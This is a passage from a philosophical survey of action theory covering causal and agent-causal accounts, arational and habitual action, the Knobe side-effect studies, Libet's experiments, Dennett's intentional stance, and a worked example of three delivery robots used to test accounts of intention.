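Velleman raised a limited version of it in 1992. People can disown the desires that move them, as when a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes lights one anyway. Velleman concluded that an action's mental causes do not always "add up to the agent's being involved", and that the standard story describes at best a defective kind of action. He still explained action by events, but proposed that one desire, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, plays the role of the agent because nobody can disown it. Bratman gives a similar role to policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons.

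Mele replied that a desire cannot be the agent, because desires do not deliberate or decide as agents do. He also thinks that a person who disowns a desire still participates in the action, though in a defective way, so the agent's role is at most reduced. The causal theory is meant to explain acting intentionally, not acting wholeheartedly or autonomously. This is a good reply to Velleman, since the smoker does light the cigarette intentionally.

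Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, makes a more radical objection, which adding further mental states cannot meet. She thinks it is a mistake to explain agency in terms of events at all. Someone who lets a telephone ring because they don't want to be disturbed does so intentionally, but there may be no event that is their letting it ring. Or suppose a woman spoils a show to take revenge on the producer. She might put a sleeping tablet in the star's drink or, if she is a performer herself, not turn up. There is a bodily movement to explain only in the first case, but "because she wanted revenge" explains both equally well.

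In reply to a similar argument about omissions, Randolph Clarke has said that someone who intentionally omits to do something usually intends not to do it, and that this intention plays an important causal role. He adds that a theory of action need not cover omissions anyway. But if the same kind of explanation applies whether or not the woman turns up, a causal theory that covers only one of the cases is awkward.

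Hornsby also argues that when we ask why someone offered a friend aspirins, we want to understand the person, not to learn why an event of offering aspirins occurred. She accepts that wanting to relieve the friend's headache causally explains the offer, but she rejects the further claim that the want is an item inside the person that caused a movement. Here she draws on Helen Steward's 1997 argument that what causal theorists call states do not belong in the same category as events. *Agency and Alienation* therefore rejects Velleman's search for an agent among the workings of the mind and recommends looking at the agent's place in the world.

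A causal theorist can agree that when we ask why someone acted, we usually want to understand the person. We can also ask why someone caught a cold without wanting to hear about viruses entering cells, but catching a cold may still consist in such events. Hornsby's point about explanation therefore does not show that acting cannot consist in events. The climber's case does not settle the question either, because the right desire, belief and movement might occur without anyone acting either because the desire and belief caused the movement in the wrong way or because no chain of events could amount to a person's acting.

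### The agent as cause and acts of will

Chisholm restored the agent's role by treating the person as a cause. On his view, known as agent causation, a lasting thing such as a climber can cause an event, and we cannot reduce this to causation by the climber's desires or any other events in him. In *Agents and their actions*, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman defend a different version, on which agents cause events but not their own actions, and actions are not events.

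Agent causation offers a simple way to distinguish letting go from losing one's grip. The climber causes his hand to open only in the first case. C. D. Broad objected that this does not explain the timing. The climber is there throughout the climb, so his presence does not explain why his hand opens at one moment rather than another. If we explain the timing by a change in him, such as a decision, we are again explaining the movement by an event.

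Volitionists such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann hold that a movement is an action if an act of will, or volition, causes it in the right way. They also hold that volitions have no causes and are actions by their own nature, which stops the regress that Gilbert Ryle alleged, in which every act of will requires another. The main objection is that if a volition simply occurs in the climber, calling it an act does not explain how he controls it. The theory also doesn't avoid deviance, since his volition to open his hand might unnerve him and make him lose his grip before he could open it.

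## Intentional actions that seem to lack a reason or an intention

Davidson's climber has a reason to let go of the rope, and perhaps an intention to, but his hand opens without his doing anything. Someone who doodles during a long meeting, by contrast, is drawing, and not by accident, but may have no purpose in drawing and may never have decided to start. This example raises doubt about whether people always act for a reason when they act intentionally. It also raises a separate doubt about whether acting intentionally always involves an intention, as it does on most causal theories now, though the standard conception does not require it.

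### Doing something for no reason

If a colleague asks the doodler why they are drawing spirals, the doodler may well answer "no reason". Anscombe accepted that people do things intentionally for no particular reason. She thought the question "Why?" still applies when the answer is "no reason", just as the question of how much money you have in your pocket still applies when the answer is "none". Unlike the man who hadn't noticed the squeak of his saw, the doodler knows what they are doing but has nothing to say in favour of it. Schlosser reports that Anscombe identified acting intentionally with acting for a reason, but her criterion seems to require only that it makes sense to ask for the agent's reason.

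On Davidson's reading of such answers, the doodler still wants to draw a spiral and believes that moving the pen like this is drawing one. This preserves the rule that every intentional action has a reason, but makes it much less informative. When we learn that someone flicked a switch because they wanted the light on, we learn why flicking it appealed to them, but when we learn that someone doodled because they wanted to doodle, we learn only that they felt like doodling, which we probably assumed already.

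### Acting out of emotion

In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse argued that some intentional actions lack reasons of Davidson's kind. People kick doors out of anger, jump up and down for joy, and cover their faces in the dark out of shame. Jane, who hates Joan, gouges the eyes out of Joan's photograph. Hursthouse called such actions "arational". Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, list three features that she thought most arational actions share. They are intentional, the agent would not have performed them without the emotion, and the agent does not believe they are a means to anything he or she values. Jane wants to gouge holes in the photograph, but she doesn't think this will hurt Joan. By contrast, Hursthouse thought someone who runs from a bull out of fear has an ordinary reason, since running is a way to stay alive.

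Hursthouse rejected two candidates for Jane's missing belief: that gouging the photograph will satisfy a desire to express her hatred, and that it will satisfy a desire for the pleasure of attacking the photograph. Scarantino and Nielsen agree that people often do such things without any such thought.

Michael Smith replied in 1998 with a simpler desire and belief. In another of Hursthouse's examples, a widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief. Smith said the widower wants to roll around in the clothes and believes he can do so by doing just what he is doing. This resembles Davidson's treatment of idle actions. Smith admitted that the explanation was "distinctly unsatisfying", because it does not tell us why anyone would want to do this. He therefore added that the man's grief explains the desire. On his account, the desire and belief still make the rolling an action.

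Peter Goldie tried to make more sense of Jane. On his account, her hatred makes it understandable that she wants to scratch out Joan's eyes. She is too civilised to do it, so she imagines doing it and attacks the photograph instead. Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine this and leave the photograph alone, so Goldie has not explained why she acts. His account also fails, as he acknowledged, for someone who angrily kicks a table that does not stand for anybody.

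Scarantino and Nielsen think that emotions can cause actions without first producing a desire and a belief. They imagine a man who feels no grief but regularly rolls around in his dead wife's clothes because he has a fetish. He has the same desire and belief as the grieving widower, so the desire and belief cannot explain what is emotional about the widower's action. That is true, but Smith did not use them to explain this.

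An example from DeLancey is more troubling for Smith. A man is so enraged by a dog that attacked his daughter that he keeps shooting it long after it is clearly dead. If he were shooting because he wanted to kill the dog and believed that shooting would kill it, he should stop when he sees that it is dead. Smith could answer that by then the man just wants to go on shooting. But one could say something similar about any intentional action, so this defence protects the rule from counterexamples by leaving it with very little content.

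In Scarantino and Nielsen's own theory, an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain goal that takes priority over whatever else the person was doing. The goal of anger, for example, is to remove an obstacle that one blames on someone. When people cannot pursue the goal directly, they may redirect the action towards something else, much as animals do when something thwarts them. If this is right, we can understand Jane's attack on the photograph only by knowing her goal, even though the attack is not a means to it.

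### Acting without a prior intention

Someone who sees a friend across the street may wave without having planned to. In 1983 John Searle dealt with such cases by distinguishing prior intentions from intentions in action. As Setiya explains the distinction, someone with an intention in action intends to be doing the thing now. The person who waves spontaneously has this kind of intention but no prior intention. Causal theorists can say that the intention sustains the waving while it lasts, so it need not come before the movement.

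Searle's distinction also offers an account of Bratman's example of catching a ball that someone throws unexpectedly. But the intention in this case plays almost none of the roles that Bratman expected plans to play. There is also a risk of assuming an intention in action merely because someone acted intentionally. The claim that all intentional actions involve intentions is more interesting if the intention explains something further, such as why a person waves more vigorously when a friend doesn't notice.

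Decisions seem to lack an intention for a different reason. If Anna intentionally decides to go to Daytona Beach, it may seem that she must already have intended to decide on Daytona Beach, in which case she had already made up her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alfred Mele's solution, which is that she intends to settle where to go. Her decision is intentional under the description "settling where to go" but not under "deciding on Daytona Beach". Similarly, Mele says that nobody can intend to remember a particular forgotten name, because they would already have to have it in mind, but they can intentionally try to bring it about that they remember it.

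### Habits and skills

Habits raise a further problem, because some may not be intentional. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, describes someone who stumbles into the kitchen every morning and grinds coffee beans. If asked why, they would say that they wanted coffee and had to grind the beans first. Carruthers argues that this is false, because entering the kitchen set off a familiar sequence of movements and the person had no goal of making coffee, even an unconscious one. On his account, people give such explanations because they automatically interpret behaviour, including their own, in terms of beliefs and desires.

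If Carruthers is right, grinding the beans is a more serious problem for the standard conception than doodling, because doodling is at least intentional. If grinding the beans is an action but is not intentional under any description, it refutes the claim that every action is intentional under some description.

Anscombe could reply that "to make coffee" shows how grinding the beans fits into what the person is doing, whether or not a thought about coffee came first. Causal theorists need a different reply, and they usually appeal to motor schemata, stored routines for familiar movements. A person's goals and longer-term intentions can call up these routines automatically, without a new decision each time. One way to test this reply is to ask whether the person would still grind the beans after giving up coffee. If they wouldn't, a goal was still controlling the habit. If they would, Carruthers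 is probably right about this person.

Another of his examples comes close to the second possibility. On a gloomy afternoon, someone goes to the upstairs bathroom for nail scissors, switches on the light and finds that they are brushing their teeth. Brushing did not help them get the scissors. If asked why they were doing it, they might have said that they hadn't realised they were, so by Anscombe's criterion it would not have been intentional. Yet it did not simply happen to them, as a sneeze might. A defender of the conception could look for something narrower that the person was doing intentionally, such as moving the brush, but the person may have been equally unaware of that. It may be better to admit that the slip shows a more basic kind of agency, as Schlosser suggests for simpler creatures.

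The standard conception can accommodate skilled actions more easily. A tennis serve at 125 miles per hour reaches the receiver in about half a second, and Carruthers points out that what we see takes almost that long to reach consciousness. A faster visual system guides the stroke. So a player who says he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to hit it across the court is mistaken if he means he did this consciously. Carruthers concludes that the stroke only seems intentional. The timing does rule out a conscious decision about this stroke, but before his opponent hit the ball, the player could already have formed an intention to return the serve. This leaves open whether intentions have to be conscious.

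Hubert Dreyfus and others make a more general case from what they call skilled coping, such as driving, improvising jazz or holding a conversation. They argue that a driver responds directly to the road. If each adjustment required a separate mental representation, they say, the driver would need an implausible number of very specific mental states, and a disposition to respond to the road explains the driving just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Dreyfus's view with a reading of the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, in which Butcher Ding works effortlessly because he has stopped thinking about what he is doing.

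Defenders of the causal theory reply that motor schemata control the adjustments, but the driver is still driving to work and would have turned off elsewhere if they had intended to go to the beach. This seems right about the journey. It does not show that the driver has a separate intention for each turn of the wheel, but on Bratman's account the driver can turn the wheel intentionally without one, like the basketball player who stops on the left foot.

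### The chairman and the environment

The man who pumps poisoned water just to do his job has a reason and an intention, but neither concerns the poisoning. Setiya thinks the man still poisons the household intentionally. On his view, anything we do intentionally either carries out an intention to do that very thing or is a foreseen or desired consequence of something else we do that carries out an intention. He adds that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, since not every such consequence is intentional.

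Philosophers had disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two randomly assigned stories. In the first, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

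Of those who read the first story, 82 per cent said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23 per cent of those who read the second said he intentionally helped it. Knobe found a similar difference when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he had done so intentionally. In earlier work with Bertram Malle, Knobe had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about, but he now thought this conclusion had been too hasty.

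Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study and counts both as successful. One was part of *Many labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 well-known findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 produced a significant effect in the original direction. Knobe's was one of them, and the difference between harm and help was larger than in his study, with a standardised effect size of 1.75 compared with 1.45.

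Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave a German version of the stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent called the help intentional. The difference was larger among managers and smaller among first-generation immigrants. It was smallest among immigrant men who belonged to a religious community and had young children, but even for them, their model predicted that 71 per cent would call the harm intentional and 43 per cent would call the help intentional.

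Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tested 16 scenarios on 416 Iranian students, 26 for each scenario, and did not find the effect in any of them. The groups were small and the scenarios varied, so this does little to undermine the result about the chairman, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that people everywhere judge all harmful side effects in the same way.

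There is much less agreement about what the effect means. In Knobe's two experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 points of blame out of 6 for the harm but only 1.4 points of praise for the help. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional. Knobe has come to think that moral judgement is part of how the concept of intentional action works. Others, including Thomas Nadelhoffer, think people are mistaken to call the harm intentional, because their urge to blame the chairman distorts their judgement of what he did.

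Some recent evidence supports the second view. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, found that people who reasoned more deliberatively or took longer to answer were less inclined to call a bad side effect intentional, as we would expect if the judgement were a hasty mistake. However, the German figures suggest that people can blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional. Those who said it was not intentional still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. It would also be surprising if nine out of ten people misapplied such an ordinary word to such a simple story.

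In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German propose that people count an outcome as intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. If the chairman had cared about the environment, he might have stopped the harmful programme, but he would still have started the helpful one. Admittedly, a chairman who hated the environment might have stopped the helpful programme. Quillien and German combine their definition with recent models of how people judge causes, which may explain why a chairman who cares about the environment comes to mind more easily than one who hates it. If this explanation works, people may be using a fairly simple concept correctly, and morality matters because it affects which alternatives they consider.

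If most people are right about the chairman, he harms the environment intentionally, although his only reason is profit and his only intention is to make it. His case is then a counterexample to the claim that people have a reason to do, and intend to do, everything they do intentionally. It is compatible with the weaker claim that every action is intentional under some description, because he intentionally starts the programme in both stories.

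### Experiments on what causes action

Even if people usually have reasons and intentions, these might not cause what they do. That would refute the causal theory but not the standard conception.

Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s are the best-known source of this doubt. He asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge to, and to report when they felt it, while he recorded their brains' electrical activity. Scientists already knew that a gradual change in this activity, the readiness potential, comes before intentional movements. Libet found that it began about 350 milliseconds before people felt the urge to move. He concluded that we do not consciously initiate our movements, and that we lack free will as we commonly think of it.

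The conclusion does not follow from the timing. A conscious intention can have causes in the brain and still cause the movement, just as a domino knocked over by another can knock over the next. The readiness potential might also be an early stage of forming the intention. Libet's participants, moreover, had already agreed to make a particular movement and only had to wait for the urge to make it. Everyday decisions are seldom like that. People usually decide when to leave for the station, for example, by looking at the timetable.

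In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed and tested a model in which this difference matters. Brain activity fluctuates at random, and in their model a movement begins when the fluctuations cross a threshold. If so, researchers who look back from each movement will tend to find rising activity, because the movement occurred only when the activity had risen. The rise need not mean that the brain had already decided to move. In the model, chance determines the timing only when no evidence or reason bears on when to move. Its success therefore suggests that Libet's results do not extend to most of our decisions. Later experiments by other researchers addressed some of the criticisms of Libet's methods, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely think the radical conclusions rest on faulty grounds.

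Daniel Wegner argued that conscious intentions are only previews of our actions rather than their causes. On his account, we feel that we are acting when an intention comes just before a movement and matches it, and we notice no other explanation. He supported this with cases in which people feel in control when they are not, or feel that they are not in control when they are. But the feeling of control can sometimes be wrong even if intentions normally cause what we intend.

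In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people seemed to invent reasons for their behaviour. For example, a shopper might pick one of several identical pairs of socks because of where it is on the table, then praise the quality of the wool. Since the pairs are identical, the wool cannot explain the choice. Peter White and others have found serious faults in the methods of this research. Even if we accept the results, Nisbett and Wilson themselves rejected the view that reasons do not cause actions. They concluded that people work out their reasons by interpreting themselves instead of observing those reasons directly, and such interpretations are often correct.

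The sock example fits Davidson's view of reasons rather well. When we say that the shopper's stated reason was not the real one, we seem to mean that it did not cause the choice. Invented reasons are a bigger problem for Anscombe, whose account relies heavily on the agent's own answer to "Why?" They also make it risky to rely on what any agent says about its reasons, including what language models say when researchers ask them to explain themselves.

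### Typically, for a reason

Causalists such as Mele accept the weaker claim that people typically act for reasons when they act intentionally, which is compatible with the cases of the doodler and Jane. Setiya likewise treats carrying out an intention as the core of intentional action, though the intention may be to do something else, as in the case of the man at the pump.

The word "typically" could mean that most intentional actions are done for a reason. That claim might be false if habits count as intentional, since habits may fill much of the day and Carruthers denies that people perform them for reasons. "Typically" could instead mean that acting for a reason is the standard case, which we use to understand the others. On this reading, the doodler who draws a spiral for no reason still acts intentionally, partly because they know what they are doing and are able to draw for a reason.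 A creature that could never act for a reason would then be much harder to count as acting intentionally than a person who sometimes acts without one.

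## How neutral the conception is about intentions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schlosser says that the standard conception does not require any particular account of what it is to act intentionally and for reasons, or of how reasons explain actions. He does not say that the conception is neutral about what intentions are, so that conclusion needs a further argument.

The standard conception seems neutral about what intentions are. It makes action depend on intentional action and links intentional action to reasons, but it contains no claim about intentions. Someone who thinks intentions are plans can therefore accept it, and so can someone who thinks they are desires combined with beliefs. Davidson changed his view of intentions in 1978 without having to change his view of which events are actions.

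The argument has a gap, because a view can exclude something without mentioning it. Volitionists hold that acts of will are actions by their own nature. Suppose someone identified intentions with acts of will and added that these need not be intentional under any description. Forming an intention would then be an action that does not depend on any intentional action, which contradicts the standard conception. But none of the main accounts of intention combines these claims, so the argument works for all of them.

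The conception also leaves open whether we should explain acting intentionally in terms of intentions or the other way round. George Wilson and Carl Ginet argue that anyone who intends to do something intends to do it intentionally, so an explanation that starts from intentions is circular. Anscombe seems to have thought that some things, such as marrying or hiring someone, can only be done intentionally. Setiya replies that people can fulfil an intention by accident. Someone who intends to skip breakfast and then forgets about breakfast does what they intended, but not intentionally. The conception is compatible with either side because it explains action in terms of intentional action without explaining intentional action itself.

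### Four questions about intentions

Philosophers who disagree about intentions may be disagreeing about any of four questions:

1. Do intentions cause actions?
2. What kind of attitude is an intention? It might be a desire combined with a belief, a judgement that an action is desirable, a plan, or a belief about what one is doing.
3. What does having such an attitude consist in? It might be a matter of inner representations, of dispositions, or of how best to interpret someone's behaviour.
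4. Must an intention be conscious?

An answer to one of these questions often leaves the others open. For example, two people can agree that intentions are plans even if one thinks a plan is something the brain stores and the other thinks having a plan is just being disposed to stick to a course of action.

The standard theory, unlike the conception, includes a claim about causes. Many writers now hold that an action is intentional only if its causal history includes an intention connected with the agent's reasons. This requirement excludes the views of Anscombe, Thompson and the teleologists, none of whom treat intentions as causes. It even excludes Davidson's 1963 view, which included mental causes but no separate state of intending among them. It does not help us choose between the remaining accounts, since Sinhababu, Bratman, Harman and Setiya can all accept it.

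In *Economics, Agency, and Causal Explanation*, William Child (2020) doubts that anyone who explains actions by reasons can leave open whether those explanations are causal. He accepts that "because" is not always causal. A striker may be offside because there were no defenders between her and the goalkeeper when a teammate passed the ball. That explains why her position counts as offside, but not why anything happened. When we say why someone acted, we do explain why something happened, and Child holds that only a causal explanation can do this. To resist this argument, teleologists must deny that last claim. They will deny it because they think the goal of an action can explain why it happened, and Child gives them little reason to change their minds.

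### Whether intentions must be conscious

Davidson imagined a cook who adds spice to a stew with the intention of improving the taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson did not think the cook had to be aware of the attitudes behind this action. He thought it was enough that, if the cook had been aware of them, he would have reasoned from them that he should add the spice.

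The standard conception allows for actions without prior conscious thought, since it requires only a connection with reasons. Schlosser remarks that few philosophers would accept that all our actions might be like this. Yet they rarely say how often conscious thought must come before action, or whether someone must at least be able to become aware of the relevant attitudes.

Psychologists have reported stronger cases. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues found that they could prime people to pursue the goal of doing a task accurately without being aware of pursuing it. The cook is not much of a problem for Anscombe, because he knows that he is adding spice and could probably say why if someone asked. Bargh's subjects knew that they were doing the task but not that they were trying to be accurate. By Anscombe's criterion, they did the task intentionally but were not intentionally accurate. Davidson's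 condition might count both as intentional, provided that the subjects would have reasoned in the right way if they had been aware of the goal.

Being aware of one's intentions is also different from having any conscious experiences. Davidson's cook is unaware of some of his attitudes, but he can smell the stew, so we cannot infer from the example whether a being that never experienced anything could have intentions.

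### The intentional stance

Suppose someone believes there is milk in the fridge. Representationalists think that this person must have an inner state that represents the milk as being there and plays the right part in producing their behaviour. Dispositionalists think that having the belief is being disposed to behave as if there were milk in the fridge. Interpretivists think that people have whatever attitudes best explain their behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that interpretivists do not think it directly matters whether there are inner states of a certain kind.

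Interpretivism and dispositionalism are closely related, and Goldstein and Levinstein quote definitions from Robert Stalnaker that combine them. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition refers to the other attitude, so we can only assign beliefs and desires together. For example, someone who walks past the fridge may think it is empty or may not want milk.

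The best-known account of how to assign mental states is Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would further its goals if its beliefs were true. Most people predict a chess computer's moves this way. They expect it to leave a knight alone if taking the knight would lose a rook.

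Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. This seems to include too much, since we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing new from this interpretation, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. He does accept thermostats, though only as a minimal case. A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen beliefs, and they are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently.

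A more serious worry is that the stance may reflect only our own limitations. Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Would people then have beliefs only from a human point of view? Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real, even if they could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would not understand what had happened unless they saw that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

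Dennett says less about what must go on inside a believer's head. He considers it beyond doubt that there is a pattern in people's behaviour, but he treats it as a separate claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it. He expects some version of this second claim to prove true, because making a system slightly more versatile can vastly increase the internal complexity it needs. The brain must have an economical way of handling that complexity, and a language-like system of representations is the only one anyone has imagined in detail. But he treats this as a hypothesis for science to test, whereas a representationalist treats inner representations as part of what it is to have a belief.

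According to Schlosser, most supporters of the standard theory side with the representationalists here. They assume that we can correctly attribute mental states to an agent only if the agent has inner states with the right contents. The standard conception does not require this assumption.

### Whether interpretivists can accept causes

If having an intention means fitting an interpretation, an intention may seem to be a summary of what someone does, which could not cause what it summarises. Child (1994), in *Causality, interpretation, and the mind*, reports that many philosophers have thought interpretation-based accounts of the mind incompatible with causal ones, though he accepts both. Davidson is a good test of whether they are compatible, because he argued that reasons are causes and also thought that we cannot separate the mind from the perspective of interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia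 of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes his denial that there is an "underlying mental reality" whose laws we could study apart from that perspective.

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, started from three principles that seem to conflict: mental events cause physical ones, as when a decision leads to the sinking of the *Bismarck*; wherever there is causation, there is a strict law; and no strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events. His solution was that every mental event is also a physical event, and that it falls under strict laws only when we describe it in physical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes this as combining mental lawlessness with the view that thoughts and actions are physical. The solution relied on his earlier point about the hurricane, that a law can cover two events without using our words for them.

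On this view, an event in a person's brain causes their hand to move, and interpretation determines whether we can describe that event as forming an intention. The event is still the cause even if the interpretation relies on what the person does afterwards. Davidson gives the example of the assassination of Archduke Ferdinand, which can also be described as the event that started the First World War. That description is true only because of what followed, but the assassination still caused the war.

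So interpretivism and causation are compatible if Davidson is right that each mental event is a physical event. Dennett's account does not guarantee that there is such an event. A system might fit the pattern of someone who intends to buy shares without containing any single event that we could identify as the forming of that intention. Child doubts Davidson's claim even for people. The events that physicists describe are far smaller and briefer than a decision. We could group all the physical events that occur where and when the decision does, but no physical science would treat the group as a single event.

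Child offers another way to combine the two ideas. If a wine glass breaks, we might explain this by identifying the cause, such as a hammer hitting it. We might also say that the glass was fragile, or that the washing-up water was too hot. These are causal explanations too. Fragility did not set off the breaking, but it helps explain why whatever did set it off had this effect. Similarly, Bob may stand on his head because he is trying to impress Claudia. What set him off may have been noticing her approach. His intention explains why noticing her led to a headstand, and it need not be an item inside him that made his legs go up. Child requires only that people could not differ in their intentions unless something physical differed too.

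This is easier for an interpretivist to accept than Davidson's solution, but it also explains less. The climber who lets go of the rope on purpose and the climber whose nerves loosen his grip both want to be rid of the weight, and in both cases that desire helps to explain causally why the hand opened. The standard theory distinguishes the two cases by the route from the intention to the movement. If the intention is more like fragility than like a hammer blow, it is not clear that there is such a route. Child does not see this as a failing, because he does not think a causal view has to analyse action into simpler parts.

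Davidson's example shows that someone can hold both views, but it doesn't show that anyone should. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that much of his philosophy starts from a view of the mind that isn't supported by anything he says about interpretation.

### Three delivery robots

An original example may show how much these disagreements matter. Three robots each have to deliver a parcel. Each can go along the canal or down the high street. Both routes take ten minutes, and side streets connect them. All three robots set off along the canal.

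- The **switcher** recalculates at every side street. If its estimate for the high street drops to 9.9 minutes while the canal stays at ten, it crosses over.
- The **keeper** stores a route at the start and follows it unless something blocks the way.
- The **reporter** also keeps to its route. In addition, it tracks what it is doing, and if someone asks, it answers that it is following the canal in order to deliver a parcel.

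Let us assume for now that each robot has a state that counts as wanting to deliver the parcel and another that counts as believing that its route leads to the destination. Does each robot intend to follow the canal all the way?

| Account of intention | Switcher | Keeper | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire with belief | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judgement | Yes, until another route looks better | Yes, if choosing the route involved judging it desirable | Same as the keeper |
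| Plan | No | Yes, if the route constrains its other plans | Same as the keeper |
| Belief about what one is doing | No | Only if it also expects to follow the route | Yes, if the belief guides it |
| Practical knowledge (Anscombe) | No | No, unless it knows what it is doing | Yes, if it does not rely on observation alone |
| Action already under way (Thompson) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goal of the movement (teleologists) | No | Yes, as a means | Yes, as a means |

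On the desire-belief account, the switcher doesn't intend to follow its current route, because Sinhababu requires that the desire lead to action without further practical reasoning, and the switcher will work out its route again at the next side street. It does intend to deliver the parcel, since it will have nothing left to work out when it reaches the door.

Davidson's later account fits the switcher surprisingly well. He compared an intention to an interim report on what looks best, and the switcher produces a new one every few metres. The keeper is harder to explain this way. It chose the canal when the routes were equally good, and it stays on the canal even when the high street becomes faster, at 9.9 minutes.

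Bratman's account favours the keeper. Suppose crossing over takes ten seconds and the switcher leaves this out of its estimates. Each time it crosses to save six seconds, it loses four overall, and plans are useful partly because they prevent such waste. But a plan has to do more than persist, since a bolt on a door also stays in place. If the keeper's stored route is a plan, it should lead the robot to turn down a second parcel due on the high street at the same time.

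For those who connect intention with self-knowledge, whether the reporter is a good candidate for having intentions depends largely on how it tracks what it is doing. Suppose it skids on a wet corner and ends up on the high street. If it then reports that it is following the high street, its record is like the list the detective made while watching the shopper. If it steers back to the canal, its record is like the shopper's own list, which is what Anscombe had in mind. A robot that reads out its position from a satellite signal knows where it is only by observation. The reporter's stated reason might also be invented, like the shoppers' remarks about the quality of the socks.

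The assumption that the robots have wants and beliefs is open to dispute. Dennett would probably grant them to all three, since treating each robot as wanting to deliver its parcel predicts much of what it does. A dispositionalist might agree, but a representationalist would want to examine how the robots work internally. Imagine a fourth robot that behaves like the keeper but stores no route and stays beside the canal only because its steering resists sharp turns. If its dispositions match the keeper's closely enough, a dispositionalist should say that it too intends to follow the canal, but a representationalist will disagree because nothing in it represents the canal route. Anyone who thinks that only a being with conscious experiences can have intentions cannot yet tell whether any of the robots has them, since the description leaves open whether the robots have experiences.

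### Neutral as stated but not when applied

The robot cases suggest that the conception stops being neutral about intentions once we apply it. It seems that we have to choose an account of intention to say whether the switcher acts intentionally, and that this choice determines the answer.

That is too strong, because the table is about intentions and the conception is about acting intentionally. If the switcher has no intention to follow the canal all the way, the Simple View implies that it does not do so intentionally. But it may still deliver the parcel intentionally, and one intentional action is enough to make it an agent. Given the assumption about wants and beliefs, the desire-belief, judgement and plan accounts allow this, and so does the teleologists' account. The accounts that require self-knowledge are the exception, because the switcher may have no view about what it is doing.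 So the debate about what kind of attitude an intention is makes less difference to the test than one might expect.

The question of what having an attitude consists in makes much more difference, because the answer determines whether the robots have any reasons to act on. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, shows how hard it is to set this question aside. O'Brien proposes conditions that an intentional agent must meet, such as the ability to get round obstacles, to revise its information rationally and to resist desires that its designer or its biology has given it, but leaves the nature of beliefs and desires for another occasion. O'Brien then imagines a computer whose designer has given it a desire-like state. The computer's information suppresses this state 80 per cent of the time and leaves it free to guide the computer's behaviour the rest of the time. O'Brien doubts that this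 makes the computer an intentional agent, because it is not clear that the computer itself is in control. But a representationalist would first have asked whether the computer's states are anything like desires. O'Brien also assumes that an intentional agent's attitudes help to generate and guide its behaviour, which comes close to answering the question about causes.

These difficulties hardly arise for ordinary human actions, such as flicking a switch or booking a hotel. Philosophers designed their accounts of intention to fit such actions, so the accounts nearly always agree about them. In practice, the conception stops being neutral when someone applies it to a being whose attitudes are in dispute.

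The standard conception can be defended as a definition even though it leaves open what intentions are, because any definition that contains a disputed term leaves that term open. Defining murder as a kind of unlawful killing, for example, does not settle which killings are unlawful, and the definition is no worse for that. But citing the standard conception alone does not show whether a robot acts, just as citing the definition of murder alone gives a judge no grounds for a verdict.

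### Trusting the verdicts that all accounts share

Perhaps we could avoid choosing an account by accepting only verdicts that every live account shares. If every account implies that the reporter acts intentionally, we do not need to know which account is right. Goldstein and Levinstein do something similar when they ask whether large language models represent the world. They draw five conditions from the leading theories of representation and test the models against each, rather than defending one theory. They contrast this method with that of Cappelen and Dever, who argue directly from what the models can do, such as answering questions and making suggestions.

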